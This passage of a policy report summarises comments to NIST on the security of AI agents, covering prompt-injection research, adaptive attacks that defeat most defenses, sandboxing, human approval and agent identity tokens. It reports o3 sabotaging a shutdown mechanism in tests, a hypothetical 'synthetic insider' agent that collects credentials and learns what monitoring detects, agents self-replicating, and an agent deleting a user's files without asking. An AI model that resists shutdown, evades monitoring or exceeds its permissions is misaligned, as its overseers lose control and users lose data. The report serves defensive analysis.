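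Hayum and colleagues cited a study by Gu and colleagues, in which the researchers put a jailbreak, an input that makes a model ignore its safety rules, into the memory of one agent in a network of a million. The agents then met in random pairs, and after 27 to 31 rounds the jailbreak had reached all of them. If each agent meets one other per round, the number affected can at most double each time, so even perfect transmission would take 20 rounds. Agents in a real company don't meet at random, as Hayum and colleagues conceded, and many never exchange messages at all.

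Agents can also fail together without an attacker. Hayum and colleagues cited experiments by Piatti and colleagues in which language models shared resources such as a fishing lake or a common pasture. Only two of the 15 models tested managed the resources sustainably. Li and colleagues described a more ordinary failure, in which one agent stalls and the others keep retrying, adding load to the systems they share. Such cascades predate language models. Hayum and colleagues gave the example of the 2010 Flash Crash, when the US stock market lost nearly $1 trillion in 15 minutes, partly because of high-speed trading programs.

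Respondents disagreed about what happened on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Mallah said the agents invented a religion, hired people and created malware, and argued that monitoring each agent separately could not have detected such group behavior. CCIA's *Comments of Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2026) cited coverage of the site but maintained that the headlines overstated what the agents could do. In its view, the real problems were exposed access keys and flawed controls on who could write to the system. These are old flaws with known remedies, but fixing them would not remove every risk. The FDD comment cited analysts who found deployed agents using prompt injection, which can be sent in an ordinary message, to make other agents delete their accounts or run financial schemes.

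### How the threats were changing

According to Anthropic, most attackers in March 2026 still made more money from phishing and ransomware than they could by attacking agents. It expected this to change as companies gave agents more sensitive data and more consequential powers. Anthropic also said that its list of attack methods came from its own research and from staff who test its products by attacking them, not from observed incidents. That disclosure is useful because respondents often described threats without saying whether they had harmed anyone. OpenClaw's catalogued flaws show that agents were vulnerable, but not how much damage attackers had done.

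Hayum and colleagues were more worried about the near future. OpenClaw, which had taken off only in late January, had become one of the fastest-growing open-source projects ever, although agents built on it were often insecure. They predicted that agents would soon be able to operate without any human in charge, earning money to pay for their own hosting and copying themselves to other machines. They recommended that CAISI identify which capabilities would signal that this was starting to happen.

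Mallah argued that models' growing ability changes the kind of threat as well as its size, because models that plan better are also better at getting around oversight. Mallah's main figure came from Palisade Research, which found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 tests. The comment doesn't describe the test conditions. The result shows that a model can behave this way, but it's a poor guide to how often agents would do so in normal use.

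In Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), Stephan Rabanser and four colleagues reported results from more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while reliability improved only a little. Their measures of reliability included whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task and whether it can tell when it's likely to fail. Larger models were sometimes less consistent than smaller ones, apparently because they had more ways to approach a task. A company that switches to a more capable model therefore can't assume that its agent has become more reliable. The study doesn't cover models released in 2026.

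### Did security hold back adoption?

Riggs and colleagues reported wide agreement that security concerns were a barrier to adoption. Hayum and colleagues went further and argued that security, more than capability, increasingly kept agents from delivering economic value. They considered the barrier fairly low for a company whose agent takes input only from trusted staff, although a careless employee can still paste in something harmful. They considered it much higher when an agent handles websites, files or messages from strangers, as it does in many of the most valuable uses. They supported the argument with hypothetical cases, such as a hijacked hospital agent that leaks patient records, and gave no count of organizations that had delayed or abandoned an agent.

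Other respondents named obstacles that are only partly about security. CCIA mainly blamed old systems that lack the interfaces an agent needs to connect safely, and also cited the lack of standard tests. TechNet listed old systems too, along with uncertainty about compliance in regulated industries and the difficulty of establishing which agent is acting and for whom. Anthropic said regulated companies wanted to use agents but had no standard way to judge how serious prompt injection would be for them.

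The Princeton University researchers gave the most demanding figure. They estimated that agents working on their own in critical infrastructure would need to succeed 99.9 to 99.999 percent of the time, and wrote that no agent at the time came close. This gap in reliability would exist even without attackers.

These answers support a weaker claim than the one in CAISI's abstract. Security worries probably slowed adoption, but respondents offered judgment and examples as evidence, and several of the obstacles they named would exist without any new threat.

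### Harm without an attacker

A model can damage confidentiality, integrity or availability even if nobody has attacked or tampered with it, and NIST counted this as a security risk. Several respondents focused their comments on this category, and some wanted to widen it.

Anthropic called such harm the central case for agents that take consequential actions. In one of its examples, a user told an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person. The user meant only that person's emails from the last month, but the agent deleted both groups. In another, an agent without access to email passed on a message by editing a calendar invitation. Both agents were pursuing the user's goal with permissions they had. Anthropic argued that NIST's existing publications have no category for this kind of failure, and Microsoft made a related point about how those publications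 define an incident, according to Wallsten and Oh Lam.

The Princeton University researchers argued that an agent can be a security problem without pursuing the wrong goal. Their example was an airline's agent that approves a refund on three of five identical attempts and refuses it on the other two. No one has deceived the agent, but the airline can't say that it enforces its own policy.

Mallah, writing for the Future of Life Institute, described a "synthetic insider", an agent with legitimate access that pursues its own aims and gradually collects data and credentials through steps that are each allowed. Access controls would not stop it, and it might learn what the monitoring is set up to detect. Mallah also wanted guidance to cover the behavior of groups of agents and the loss of human skill when a company hands agents so much work that its staff can no longer take it back.

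The Box Commons, a trade association in formation that develops credentials for AI behavior, took the widest view. Its *Comment on NIST CAISI RFI 2025-0035* (2026) called NIST's framing "dangerously incomplete" and asked NIST to recognize "behavioral safety" as a separate security domain. The association's main evidence was two lawsuits over users' deaths, one involving a companion chatbot and the other Google's Gemini. It argued that encryption and access controls do nothing to stop a system from encouraging a suicidal user. It also argued that insurers need a standard way to assess such behavior, and it hopes to supply the certification itself.

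This criticism is partly mistaken, because The Box Commons described NIST's framing as one about adversarial threats when NIST had explicitly included uncompromised models. The criticism is stronger on which harms NIST counts. A chatbot can deepen someone's despair without leaking data, altering records or becoming unavailable, so that harm would fall outside NIST's category however serious it was. Such a chatbot would probably also fall outside the request, which excluded chatbots that don't act autonomously.

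Some groups that do not favor more regulation also supported including behavior. The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) wrote that NIST "rightly recognizes" that AI safety and security are "inextricably linked". TechNet, which opposes prescriptive rules, listed harm from a series of steps that each look harmless as one of the main risks.

There is still a good case for a narrower scope. Security specialists plan for an opponent who searches for the weakest point. A flaw that would show up by accident once in a million tasks may show up every day once an attacker has found it, so accident rates are a poor guide to how a system will hold up under attack. Attacks and accidents also have different remedies. Blocking a sender may stop an attack, but it won't stop an agent from misreading its owner's instructions.

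Defining threats broadly can also leave a security team less time for break-ins. Li and colleagues counted it as a possible integrity violation when an agent buys from one vendor although another sells the same quality for less. If a poor purchase is a security matter, so are most mistakes, and the team would have to investigate them all. Anthropic conceded that whether an agent's shortcut was clever or unwanted often depends on context that no definition can settle in advance. CCIA similarly wanted new laws only where someone had demonstrated a gap, and pointed out that consumer protection law already covers unfair and deceptive practices.

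The main difficulty with the narrow scope is that the cause of a failure may not be clear at first. When the invoice assistant pays the wrong account, the owner doesn't know whether a stranger hijacked it or it misread a number. Hayum and colleagues noted that compromised agents may leave no clear trace beyond slightly wrong outputs that look legitimate. A team that handled only attacks would have to investigate the payment before it knew whether the case was its responsibility. Some precautions, such as a limit on payments and a record of what the agent read, help in either case.

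NIST's middle position therefore seems reasonable for guidance on agents. It covers the mistaken payment and the fraudulent one, because both corrupt the company's accounts. It leaves out the chatbot that fails a person in crisis, a problem that requires knowledge of psychology and medicine that security specialists usually lack. The synthetic insider fits NIST's category if it leaks or alters data. The gradual loss of human skill fits less well, because it can go on for years before anything breaks.

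## Should protection sit in the model or outside it?

A cap on payments works the same way whether a stranger has hijacked the invoice assistant or the assistant has misread a number. Training a model to ignore strangers' instructions helps only against the hijacking. NIST asked about both kinds of control in question 2(a) and grouped them into three layers: the model, the system around it, and human oversight. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, respondents thought defenses in the model were not enough by themselves. The respondents disagreed more about what should surround the model and how much of an agent's work fixed rules can govern.

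### Training the model

Developers can train a model to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by source. They can also generate many attacks and train the model to ignore them. Many developers add a classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that checks the main model's inputs or outputs and flags anything suspicious.

Hayum and colleagues thought these methods promising, but their strongest figures came from chatbots. Anthropic had trained classifiers to catch dangerous content, and testers found only four universal jailbreaks, inputs that defeat the safeguard on almost any question. Each took an average of 27 hours to find. Testers found none in 1,700 hours of attacks on the next version, which added about 1 percent to the computation required.

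Payment fraud is probably harder for a classifier to detect, because a fraudulent invoice looks much like a legitimate one. Hayum and colleagues acknowledged that developers still had to extend these methods from chatbots to agents. They also cited a talk in which the security researcher Nicholas Carlini said that his field had written over 9,000 papers in ten years "and got nowhere".

In the invoice example, training has a good chance of stopping the crude version of the attack, a hidden instruction to make a payment. It is less effective against an email that looks like a supplier's invoice but gives the stranger's account number, because that email contains no out-of-place instruction. To reject it, the assistant would have to know the supplier's real account number, which it can't learn from training on attacks.

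### Where the 90 percent figure comes from

Wallsten and Oh Lam reported that the Foundation for American Innovation and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) cited adaptive attacks that beat defenses more than 90 percent of the time, but they didn't name the study. The number almost certainly comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, which appeared in October 2025, five months before comments closed. Hayum and colleagues cited that paper for the same number, and it covers both jailbreaks and prompt injections, as the figure in the two comments does. In the summary of its comment, the Foundation for American Innovation argued that restrictions on a model's behavior are not enough, but gave no figure.

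Nasr and colleagues, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defenses. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but their tests usually relied on a fixed list of attacks written before the defense existed. Nasr and colleagues instead tried an attack, changed its wording based on the result, and tried again. They had three automated methods for this and also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants. For each defense, they picked the method they thought most likely to work.

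Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, which use special prompts to keep the model on the user's task, let through as few as 1 percent of static attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded against them more than 95 percent of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, which trains the model itself, the success rate rose from 2 percent for static attacks to 96 percent for adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12 defenses, but 71 percent of the time against PIGuard, a classifier. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the human attackers collectively succeeded every time.

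The figure is roughly the share of test cases in which an attacker with ample computing power eventually found wording that succeeded, after many tries. It doesn't mean that nine out of ten hostile emails will work. In some tests, the attacker could also see how suspicious the classifier was of each attempt. A stranger who emails a small business learns much less, mainly whether the money arrives. But the stranger can buy the same assistant, test emails on it privately, and send only one that worked.

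The figure also includes defenses outside the model. Three of the 12 defenses train the model, three add wording to the prompt, four are separate classifiers, and two use hidden tests to detect whether an injection has worked. NIST listed prompt engineering under system controls, so the study covers NIST's second layer as well as its first. A defense outside the model can fail in the same way the model does if it relies on another model's judgment. Whether a model makes the final decision therefore matters more than where the control sits.

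The result deserves more weight because several of the researchers worked for companies that sell models and would benefit if training were enough. But most of the defenses were research prototypes, and the models behind them are now old.

### Have models become harder to hijack?

Later tests confirm that static attacks make a defense look stronger than it is, though by varying amounts. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the highest attack success rate on one small open model, averaged across defenses, rose from 21.7 percent with static attacks to 41.8 percent with adaptive ones. On a second small model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

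Attackers also benefit from repeated attempts. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quoted Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks. Attackers succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with a hundred. If each attempt had had an independent 4.7 percent chance, attackers would have succeeded within a hundred attempts more than 99 percent of the time, so some cases were probably much harder to break than others. Even so, a low success rate for a single attempt offers little reassurance when an attacker can send another email for free.

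The most informative recent test comes from Google DeepMind's *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., November 2026), in which 16 cooperating AI agents wrote injections. The agents shared notes and had up to 320 tries at each of 100 scenarios. To succeed, an injection had to make the target model use a tool unrelated to its task. In one scenario, it had to make a model that was booking a tutoring session log somebody's blood pressure.

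Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust of the seven models tested, resisted hijacking in 87 of the 100 scenarios through the first 150 tries, and in 66 through the full budget. Three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each resisted in only one. The choice of model therefore greatly affects how easily an agent can be hijacked.

The attacker's ability mattered too. Over 150 tries, Gemini 4 Argon resisted each weaker attacker in at least 96 percent of scenarios, but it resisted another copy of itself in only 87 percent. A defense that works today may therefore fail when a better attacker becomes available.

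Kurakin and colleagues switched off the protections that Google normally places outside its models and tested attacks with harmless goals. A model might refuse to wire money to a stranger but agree to log a blood pressure reading. They chose harmless goals to test whether a model follows the right person's instructions, not whether it recognizes danger, and because an attacker can sometimes combine harmless steps into a harmful result. They also reported that attacks written by people in a public competition now succeed less than 1 percent of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models, so a company that relied on that test alone would have thought the problem nearly solved.

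Some newer defenses still lack a valid adaptive test. *RAISED*, which presents a training method from October 2026, makes claims only about static attacks. Its developers also tried an adaptive attacker, but it got no useful feedback and could not improve. *RAISED* correctly says that this failure is not evidence of robustness.

### Fixed rules around the model

With deterministic enforcement, the scaffold sends each of the model's proposed actions to a program that checks it against written rules. The program doesn't interpret the stranger's email, so nothing in the email can change how it applies those rules.

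The simplest rules come from the principle of least privilege. The invoice assistant needs to read mail and submit payments, but it doesn't need to edit the list of suppliers, raise its own payment limit or open the payroll. If the scaffold never gives it those tools, no injection can make the assistant use them. Least privilege doesn't stop the fraudulent payment, because the assistant's job requires it to submit payments.

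Hayum and colleagues used an email example to show what further rules can do. In one design, a planning model decides on the steps before it receives any outside text, and software locks those steps in. A second model then carries them out. If the plan is to read Bob's email and send him a reply, hidden text in the email can't add a step. But the second model has to get Bob's address from that same email, so hidden text can still make it send the reply to an attacker.

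In their example, the protection is CaMeL, a system that labels every piece of data with its source. Before the email goes out, a fixed rule checks whether the recipient's address is in the user's approved contacts and blocks the message if it isn't.

For the invoice assistant, a locked plan might be to read the message, extract the amount and account number, and pay. The stranger can't change that plan to "forward the whole inbox", but he can still supply his own account number. A second rule stops him by allowing payments only to accounts the owner has entered in the supplier list. It also stops the delayed attack in which the assistant saves a false bank account in its notes, as long as the assistant can't write to the list.

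The rule allows an inflated invoice from a real supplier, and it blocks an honest supplier who has changed banks until the owner updates the list. If a stranger persuades the owner to make that update, the rule will allow payments to the wrong account. Narisetty and colleagues called source labeling under-specified in every system they surveyed, and noted that a user who pastes in a stranger's text may give it the user's own authority. Rules also can't do much about prose, because an injection that distorts a summary of the month's spending may not break any rule that software can check.

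According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Perplexity, the Frontier Model Forum, Elastic and CrowdStrike all argued for at least one layer of protection outside the model. Amazon described such limits as a "security box" that makes agents usable.

The best evidence for fixed rules comes from a narrower problem. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker tried to make chat models reveal secrets they had been told to keep. Every defense that relied on the model eventually broke. Ordinary code that checked each answer before delivery let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. But code can search an answer for a known password much more easily than it can decide whether a payment is legitimate.

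There is less evidence for agents. Narisetty and colleagues found that researchers had tested most such systems mainly on static attacks, which had also made the 12 defenses look strong. Narisetty's team then tested Progent, which checks each tool request against a set of permissions. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8 percent to 4.2 percent, and an adaptive attack did no better, succeeding 2.6 percent of the time.

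They acknowledged that this proves little because they used one small model and one handwritten attack, whose gentler wording may have made the agent less likely to obey it. They also work for LaunchSafe, which is building security products on this approach. Progent is only partly deterministic, because a language model writes its permissions and can widen them during a task. A handwritten rule about supplier accounts would avoid that weakness but require manual work.

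### What the rules cost

An agent that does nothing is perfectly secure, so a low attack success rate means little unless it is reported with the share of tasks the agent still completes. Narisetty and colleagues measured both on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated tasks and attacks.

| Application | Attack success, without Progent | Attack success, with Progent | Tasks completed, without Progent | Tasks completed, with Progent |
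|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack (team messaging) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace (such as email and calendar) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

Progent's results varied by application, which the average doesn't show. In banking, it stopped nine out of ten attacks that had succeeded without it, and the agent completed just as many tasks. In the workspace tests, it halved the number of completed tasks and had no successful attacks to stop. This may be because a payment has only a few fields to check, while office work is less predictable. Each application had only eight user tasks, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern. Progent also made about 15 times as many calls to the model for each task, which adds expense and delay.

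CaMeL caused a smaller drop in completed tasks. On a stronger model, it completed 77 percent of tasks under attack, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent, and no attack of the kinds its designers considered succeeded. It nearly tripled the amount of text going in and out of the model. Developers must also rebuild the agent to use CaMeL, whereas they can place Progent in front of an existing one.

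Some of this loss in performance may be avoidable. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) found that the planning model in existing systems has no information about which rules the software will enforce, so it may plan steps that those rules block. The paper introduced a planner that takes the rules into account. It also argued for measuring how autonomously an agent can work as well as how many tasks it completes, because deterministic defenses compare badly on completed tasks alone.

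Even a well-designed rule needs somebody to write it and keep it up to date, and no benchmark measures that work. Hayum and colleagues expected most users not to do it, and wanted developers and employers to set safe defaults. An owner who has to add every new supplier by hand may decide the assistant isn't worth having, or turn the rule off.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach if it runs harmful code. This matters most for coding agents, which write and run programs. Cognition AI, which makes the coding agent Devin, told NIST that such agents should run in virtual machines instead of containers.

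Containers and virtual machines differ in how they use the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls memory, files and devices. Containers keep programs apart, but they all share the kernel of the machine they run on. If an agent finds a flaw in that kernel, it may escape its container and reach the files and passwords in every other container there. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an agent that breaks that kernel is still inside the virtual machine and has to get past another layer of software, the hypervisor, to escape.

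Cognition made the case at greater length the next month in *The Cost of Building Cloud Agents* (2026). It runs each Devin session in a microVM, a small virtual machine that starts quickly. The post is also an advertisement, since Cognition sells this infrastructure and argued that it is so hard to build that most companies should buy it. But Docker, the company best known for containers, also puts each coding agent in its own microVM, and gives the shared kernel as the reason.

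A stronger sandbox doesn't protect what the owner gives the agent access to. Docker's sandboxes, for example, can share a folder with the user's machine, and an agent can damage that folder from inside the sandbox. Similarly, if the invoice assistant runs a program from a stranger's attachment, a sandbox can keep the program away from the owner's other files. But it won't stop the fraudulent payment, because the payment goes through a channel the owner deliberately opened.

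Many products also lack internal separation between components. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, examined OpenClaw and three similar assistants, including one that wraps an existing agent in a secure environment. All four mixed trusted and untrusted text in the model's input. They also enforced limits on file access with the same privileges they used to process incoming text, so an attacker who took over one function could interfere with the other. Operating systems have separated such functions for decades. Pirch and colleagues concluded that established techniques could fix many of the flaws, but that running these agents safely required detailed knowledge and careful configuration.

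Protections at the system layer vary in maturity. Wallsten and Oh Lam found that the most recommended combination was least privilege, isolation and control of agents while they run, with support from Booz Allen, Palo Alto Networks, Red Hat and others. Least privilege and isolation are mature in ordinary software, but popular agents often lack them. Programs that check an agent's individual actions are mostly research prototypes.

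### Undoing what an agent did

In question 4(b), NIST asked how far developers had got with undoing an agent's unwanted actions. Rollback works well when all of an action's effects are inside a system the owner controls. A code repository keeps earlier versions, so a programmer can reverse an agent's change. Cognition can save the complete state of a virtual machine and restore it later. Cognition presented this as a way to pause long jobs, but restoring a saved state is also a way to recover from a mistake.

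Restoring the machine doesn't undo what the agent did outside it. Hayum and colleagues counted draft emails and pending code changes as reversible, and money transfers and deleted data as irreversible. But a backup makes a deletion reversible, and a bank may recover a transfer if the owner reports it before the recipient withdraws the money. A company may be able to cancel a contract if the law or the other party allows it. The owner can't make a recipient forget an email. If an attacker has copied a password, the owner can change it but can't take it back.

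Rollback also requires knowing how far back to go. If the invoice assistant saved a false account number in March and paid the stranger in April, restoring the April copy of its notes would restore the false number too.

Designers can make some irreversible actions reversible by delaying them. An assistant can save a reply as a draft, or schedule a payment for the next morning so that the owner has a night to cancel it. This gives up some of the speed that makes agents attractive. In their joint response, the computing research groups CCC and CRA (2026) warned that fast, high-stakes actions without immediate human approval leave little time to stop a malicious one. A delay helps only if a person or program checks the payment before it goes out.

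### Asking a person

Several companies, including ServiceNow, Docusign, Intuit and Okta, told NIST that human oversight should increase with the stakes. An agent might file a document without asking, but need a person's approval to sign one. Docusign described a hypothetical agent that completes a $1 million contract renewal with no checkpoint. Docusign sells contract software and would benefit if customers wanted more checkpoints in it, but the example is still a good one because an agent that renews a contract may be acting within its permissions. A rule can flag the large sum, but a person has to decide whether the company still wants the service.

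Human approval fails as a safeguard if the agent decides when to ask for it. Hayum and colleagues cited an agent that misunderstood an instruction and deleted all the files on a user's hard drive without checking with the user. They also described an agent that takes 50 actions and presents three for approval, which they called an "illusion of oversight". They recommended that developers build in, as defaults, written criteria for when an agent must stop and ask. Such criteria work best as deterministic rules, so that the scaffold holds back the action whether or not the model flags it for approval.

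People can also approve actions too easily. Someone who has approved forty honest invoices is likely to approve the next one without reading it. Narisetty and colleagues pointed out that some of the strictest technical defenses worsen this approval fatigue. CaMeL, for example, asks the user when it can't determine whether an action is safe. Each request also gives an attacker a chance to deceive the user. Narisetty and colleagues proposed that tests of agent defenses record how often the user has to approve something, which would show whether a defense solves the problem or leaves it to the user.

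Suppose the owner of the small business requires approval for every payment above $1,000. The owner may then notice a stranger's demand for $5,000, but the agent could still pay a demand for $900 without asking. If the approval screen shows only the supplier's name and the amount, the owner will also approve a payment to the wrong account, because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

A better rule would require the owner's approval for any payment to a new account, whatever the amount. Such requests would be rare enough for the owner to take seriously. The approval screen should show the account number from the payment order, not from the assistant's description, which may be false if the assistant has been hijacked. The owner can then call the supplier on a number already on file. This catches fraud that the model missed and lets the owner pay an honest supplier who has changed banks, whom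 a fixed rule alone would have blocked.

### Where developers and security firms differed

Developers and security firms largely agreed that an agent needs limits that don't depend on the model's good judgment, but they differed on what those limits can achieve. Cybersecurity Dive reported that BSA, a software trade group, told NIST that rule-based controls are hard to apply because agents behave unpredictably, and that fixed policies are hard to enforce because agents switch between tools. CCIA wanted protection both in the model and outside it, comparing this to how a car needs seatbelts and brakes but also a driver who can sense a hazard.

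BSA's objection applies mainly to general-purpose assistants. Nobody can list in advance every tool and recipient such an assistant may need, so strict rules will block legitimate work. The objection is weaker for single high-stakes actions, such as payments. Software can check a payment's amount and destination even if the steps that led the assistant to it were unpredictable. CCIA's comparison is more useful here because it gives the two kinds of protection different roles. Fixed rules can limit the damage from a payment, but it takes judgment, by a model or a person, to recognize that a plausible invoice is for work nobody did.

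Companies' commercial interests may affect which approach they emphasize. Elastic, which sells software for searching and monitoring data, proposed a security center that would isolate suspicious agents and roll back their actions before failures spread. The Foundation for American Innovation, which sells no such product, also wanted a separate technical layer to oversee agents while they run. It argued that limiting access leaves some risk, because an agent with valid credentials and properly granted permissions can still depart from its purpose.

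## How should an agent be identified and authorized?

A cap on the invoice assistant's payments works only if the software enforcing it can distinguish the assistant from its owner. Often it can't, because the owner has given the assistant their own password. The OpenID Foundation told NIST that this practice, rather than any new kind of exploit, was the most pressing security threat to agents.

### The borrowed login

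If the assistant logs in as the owner, the bank's records show the owner making every payment. If a payment goes to a stranger, no one can tell from the records who ordered it. The assistant can also do everything the owner can, such as changing the payroll, although its job is to pay invoices. The owner can't shut the assistant out without changing the password, which locks out every other program using it.

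Members of the OpenID Foundation's group had seen agents use people's logins for high-stakes work. Private equity firms had assistants that used partners' logins to read email and files for merger deals, and insurers had agents that decided claims while logged in as human adjusters. In both cases, the work was logged under the name of a person who hadn't done it. Enterprise Security Tech reported that the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners had similarly warned that hijacked agents could approve payments or change contracts while looking legitimate in the logs.

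Stronger login checks don't solve this. Persona (2026), which sells identity verification, pointed out that an agent can pass all three classic kinds of check (something the user knows, has or is) if the user has legitimately delegated the login to it.

Many companies use an API key instead, a fixed string of characters that a program sends to a service to gain access. According to figures cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), 45.6 percent of organizations run agents on shared API keys, and only 21.9 percent treat agents as having their own identities. A shared key keeps the agent out of the owner's account, but anyone who copies the key can use it, and the service can't tell one holder from another. The OpenID Foundation said that most language model services, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, still required API keys for direct access in March 2026.

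### Which agent, and acting for whom?

Identification gives the agent a name, so that a log can record "invoice assistant 7" instead of the owner. Authentication proves that the agent is invoice assistant 7, for example with a cryptographic key that no other program holds. Authorization determines what the agent may do. Delegation means that the owner gives the agent part of their authority, and that the bank can see whose authority it is. A company can get one of these right and another wrong. For example, an assistant might reliably prove its identity but also have permission to empty the account.

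It is also hard to decide what the name refers to. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the trained model, the agent someone configures from it by adding instructions and tools, and the running process. Thousands of customers may share the model, and a process may last only minutes. The configured agent is closest to what the owner means by "the assistant", but anyone with access can rewrite its instructions.

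The OpenID Foundation wanted an agent's identity to include its configuration, because two agents built on the same model can behave very differently. It left open whether an agent keeps its identity after an update. If it does, a heavily rewritten agent inherits the permissions granted to its predecessor. If every edit creates a new identity, someone has to reapprove the agent's permissions each time, and will probably stop reading the requests. Requiring new approval only when an agent gets new tools or a new purpose might be a workable compromise.

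OAuth, the main standard for delegating access online, assumes that one person grants access to one program, which is a problem for agents shared by several people. The foundation described an agent that serves a Slack channel of twelve people with different permissions. An agent that can open only the files all twelve may see won't be much use to the finance director, but one that can open any file at least one of them may see could show the payroll to an intern.

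### One payment from start to finish

Suppose the owner asks the assistant to pay the month's invoices, including one for $1,200 from a supplier called Hill Paper. The assistant passes the job to a payment agent, which deals with the bank. Each agent has its own key. The company also runs a token service, which issues small signed records, called tokens, that a program presents to show what it may do.

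1. The owner logs in to the token service and approves the task. The assistant proves its identity with its own key and receives a first token. It never sees the owner's password.
2. The assistant reads the invoice. It exchanges its token for a narrower one and sends that to the payment agent with the job.
3. The payment agent exchanges the second token for a third, which only the bank will accept.
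4. The bank checks the signature and the expiry time, and makes the payment agent prove that it holds the matching key. Then it pays and logs the whole chain.

| | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who presents it | Assistant | Assistant | Payment agent |
| Who accepts it | Company mailbox and token service | Payment agent and token service | Bank |
| Whose authority | Owner | Owner | Owner |
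| Agents on record | Assistant | Assistant | Assistant and payment agent |
| What it allows | Reading invoices and requesting payments of up to $2,000 to listed suppliers | One payment of up to $1,200 to Hill Paper | One payment of $1,200 to Hill Paper's account on file |
| Lifetime | 15 minutes | 5 minutes | 2 minutes |

The permissions shrink with each delegation. Otsuka and colleagues treat this as the defining constraint on delegation, because otherwise a sub-agent could collect powers the owner never granted. The owner approves the task once, in terms that software can enforce, instead of clicking "allow" at every step. The OpenID Foundation preferred such advance policies as a remedy for approval fatigue.

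If the owner sees something odd and disables the assistant, the token service immediately stops issuing tokens to it, and the owner's own login keeps working. Tokens already issued are harder to revoke. The bank can check each token with the token service before acting on it, but this adds a delay and fails if the service is down. If the bank instead accepts any unexpired token, the third token still works for up to two minutes. The foundation wanted most agents' tokens to expire within minutes and services to be able to reject them sooner. Its members had found tokens in production use that lasted four months.

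Existing standards cover only part of this chain. Otsuka and colleagues judged that OAuth handles a single step of delegation well but has no way to link several. The OpenID Foundation warned that in a longer chain, the last service may receive only a request from some agent, with no record of the person or other agents behind it. Engineers are developing a format called transaction tokens to carry that history, but few systems used it when the foundation commented.

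### What the proposals would add to SP 800-63

NIST's digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63, are the obvious place for such rules. The OpenID Foundation called SP 800-63B, which covers credentials, a useful starting point but noted that NIST wrote it for human users. The foundation wanted guidance that sets maximum lifetimes for agents' tokens and requires every log entry to identify both the agent and the person or organization it acts for. It also wanted NIST to state plainly that sharing credentials with agents is unacceptable. It considered this statement the most valuable thing NIST could provide, because companies had no official text to cite when a vendor's product depended on the customer's password.

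The bank in the example has to know that the company's token service is genuine. It could enter one customer's key by hand, but not ten thousand. The foundation's larger proposal is therefore a "trust fabric" between organizations, in which a few widely trusted bodies vouch for the services that issue tokens, and those services publish signed descriptions of their keys and powers. The foundation's own standard, OpenID Federation, is one way to build it.

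The foundation cited cable modems as a precedent. Hundreds of millions of them carry certificates and check that their software has a valid signature before running it. This is good evidence that certificates can be administered at scale, but weaker evidence about how agents will behave. Even when its software is approved, an agent may follow instructions in a stranger's email, whereas a modem mostly does what its maker approved.

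According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the Better Identity Coalition noted that websites now try to block automated visitors, and that online shops will need to distinguish a customer's agent from a malicious bot. The coalition proposed standards that cryptographically bind an agent to the person who authorized it, without exposing that person's login. SP 800-63 already covers how to verify a person, so the new standards would extend that verification to a program acting for them. This could also reduce privacy if a shop that now sees an anonymous visitor receives a verified name. A credential showing only that a verified person authorized the agent would avoid much of that loss.

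Okta's "first-class digital identities" would fit most easily inside a company. An agent would have its own account, as an employee does, and the company could limit or close it separately. Guidelines written for people would need rules for opening and closing agents' accounts. Such accounts wouldn't help a shop that deals with an agent it doesn't know.

GoDaddy's naming service, based on web domains, addresses that case. If an agent's name belongs to a bank's domain, an outsider can check that whoever controls the domain approved it. It would give SP 800-63 an identifier that works beyond one company. But controlling a domain doesn't show that the owner is honest, and a fraudster can register a plausible one for a few dollars. The OpenID Foundation also wanted identifiers that outsiders can look up, but thought the boundary within which an organization registers its agents didn't have to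 follow domain names.

The sponsors of these proposals are rivals, but the proposals overlap less than that might suggest, and a company could use them together. It could give its assistant an account, bind it to the owner and publish its name under the company's domain. The remaining difficulty is getting banks and shops to accept the result.

### Signed messages and the origin of data

Anyone who steals an ordinary token can use it. A method called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession can prevent this. The payment agent signs each request with its secret key, and the bank checks the signature against the matching public key recorded in the token. A thief who copies the token but not the secret key can't use it.

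The OpenID Foundation also wanted signatures on the descriptions that developers publish for their tools and agents. In March 2026, developers usually distributed these informally and unsigned. A signature would reveal whether an outsider had altered a description, but it wouldn't catch a developer who turns malicious. The foundation described researchers' demonstrations in which a harmless-looking tool, such as one that supplies a random daily fact, later changed its behavior to steal data. The developer of such a tool could sign the new version too, so agents would need to notice the change and ask for approval again.

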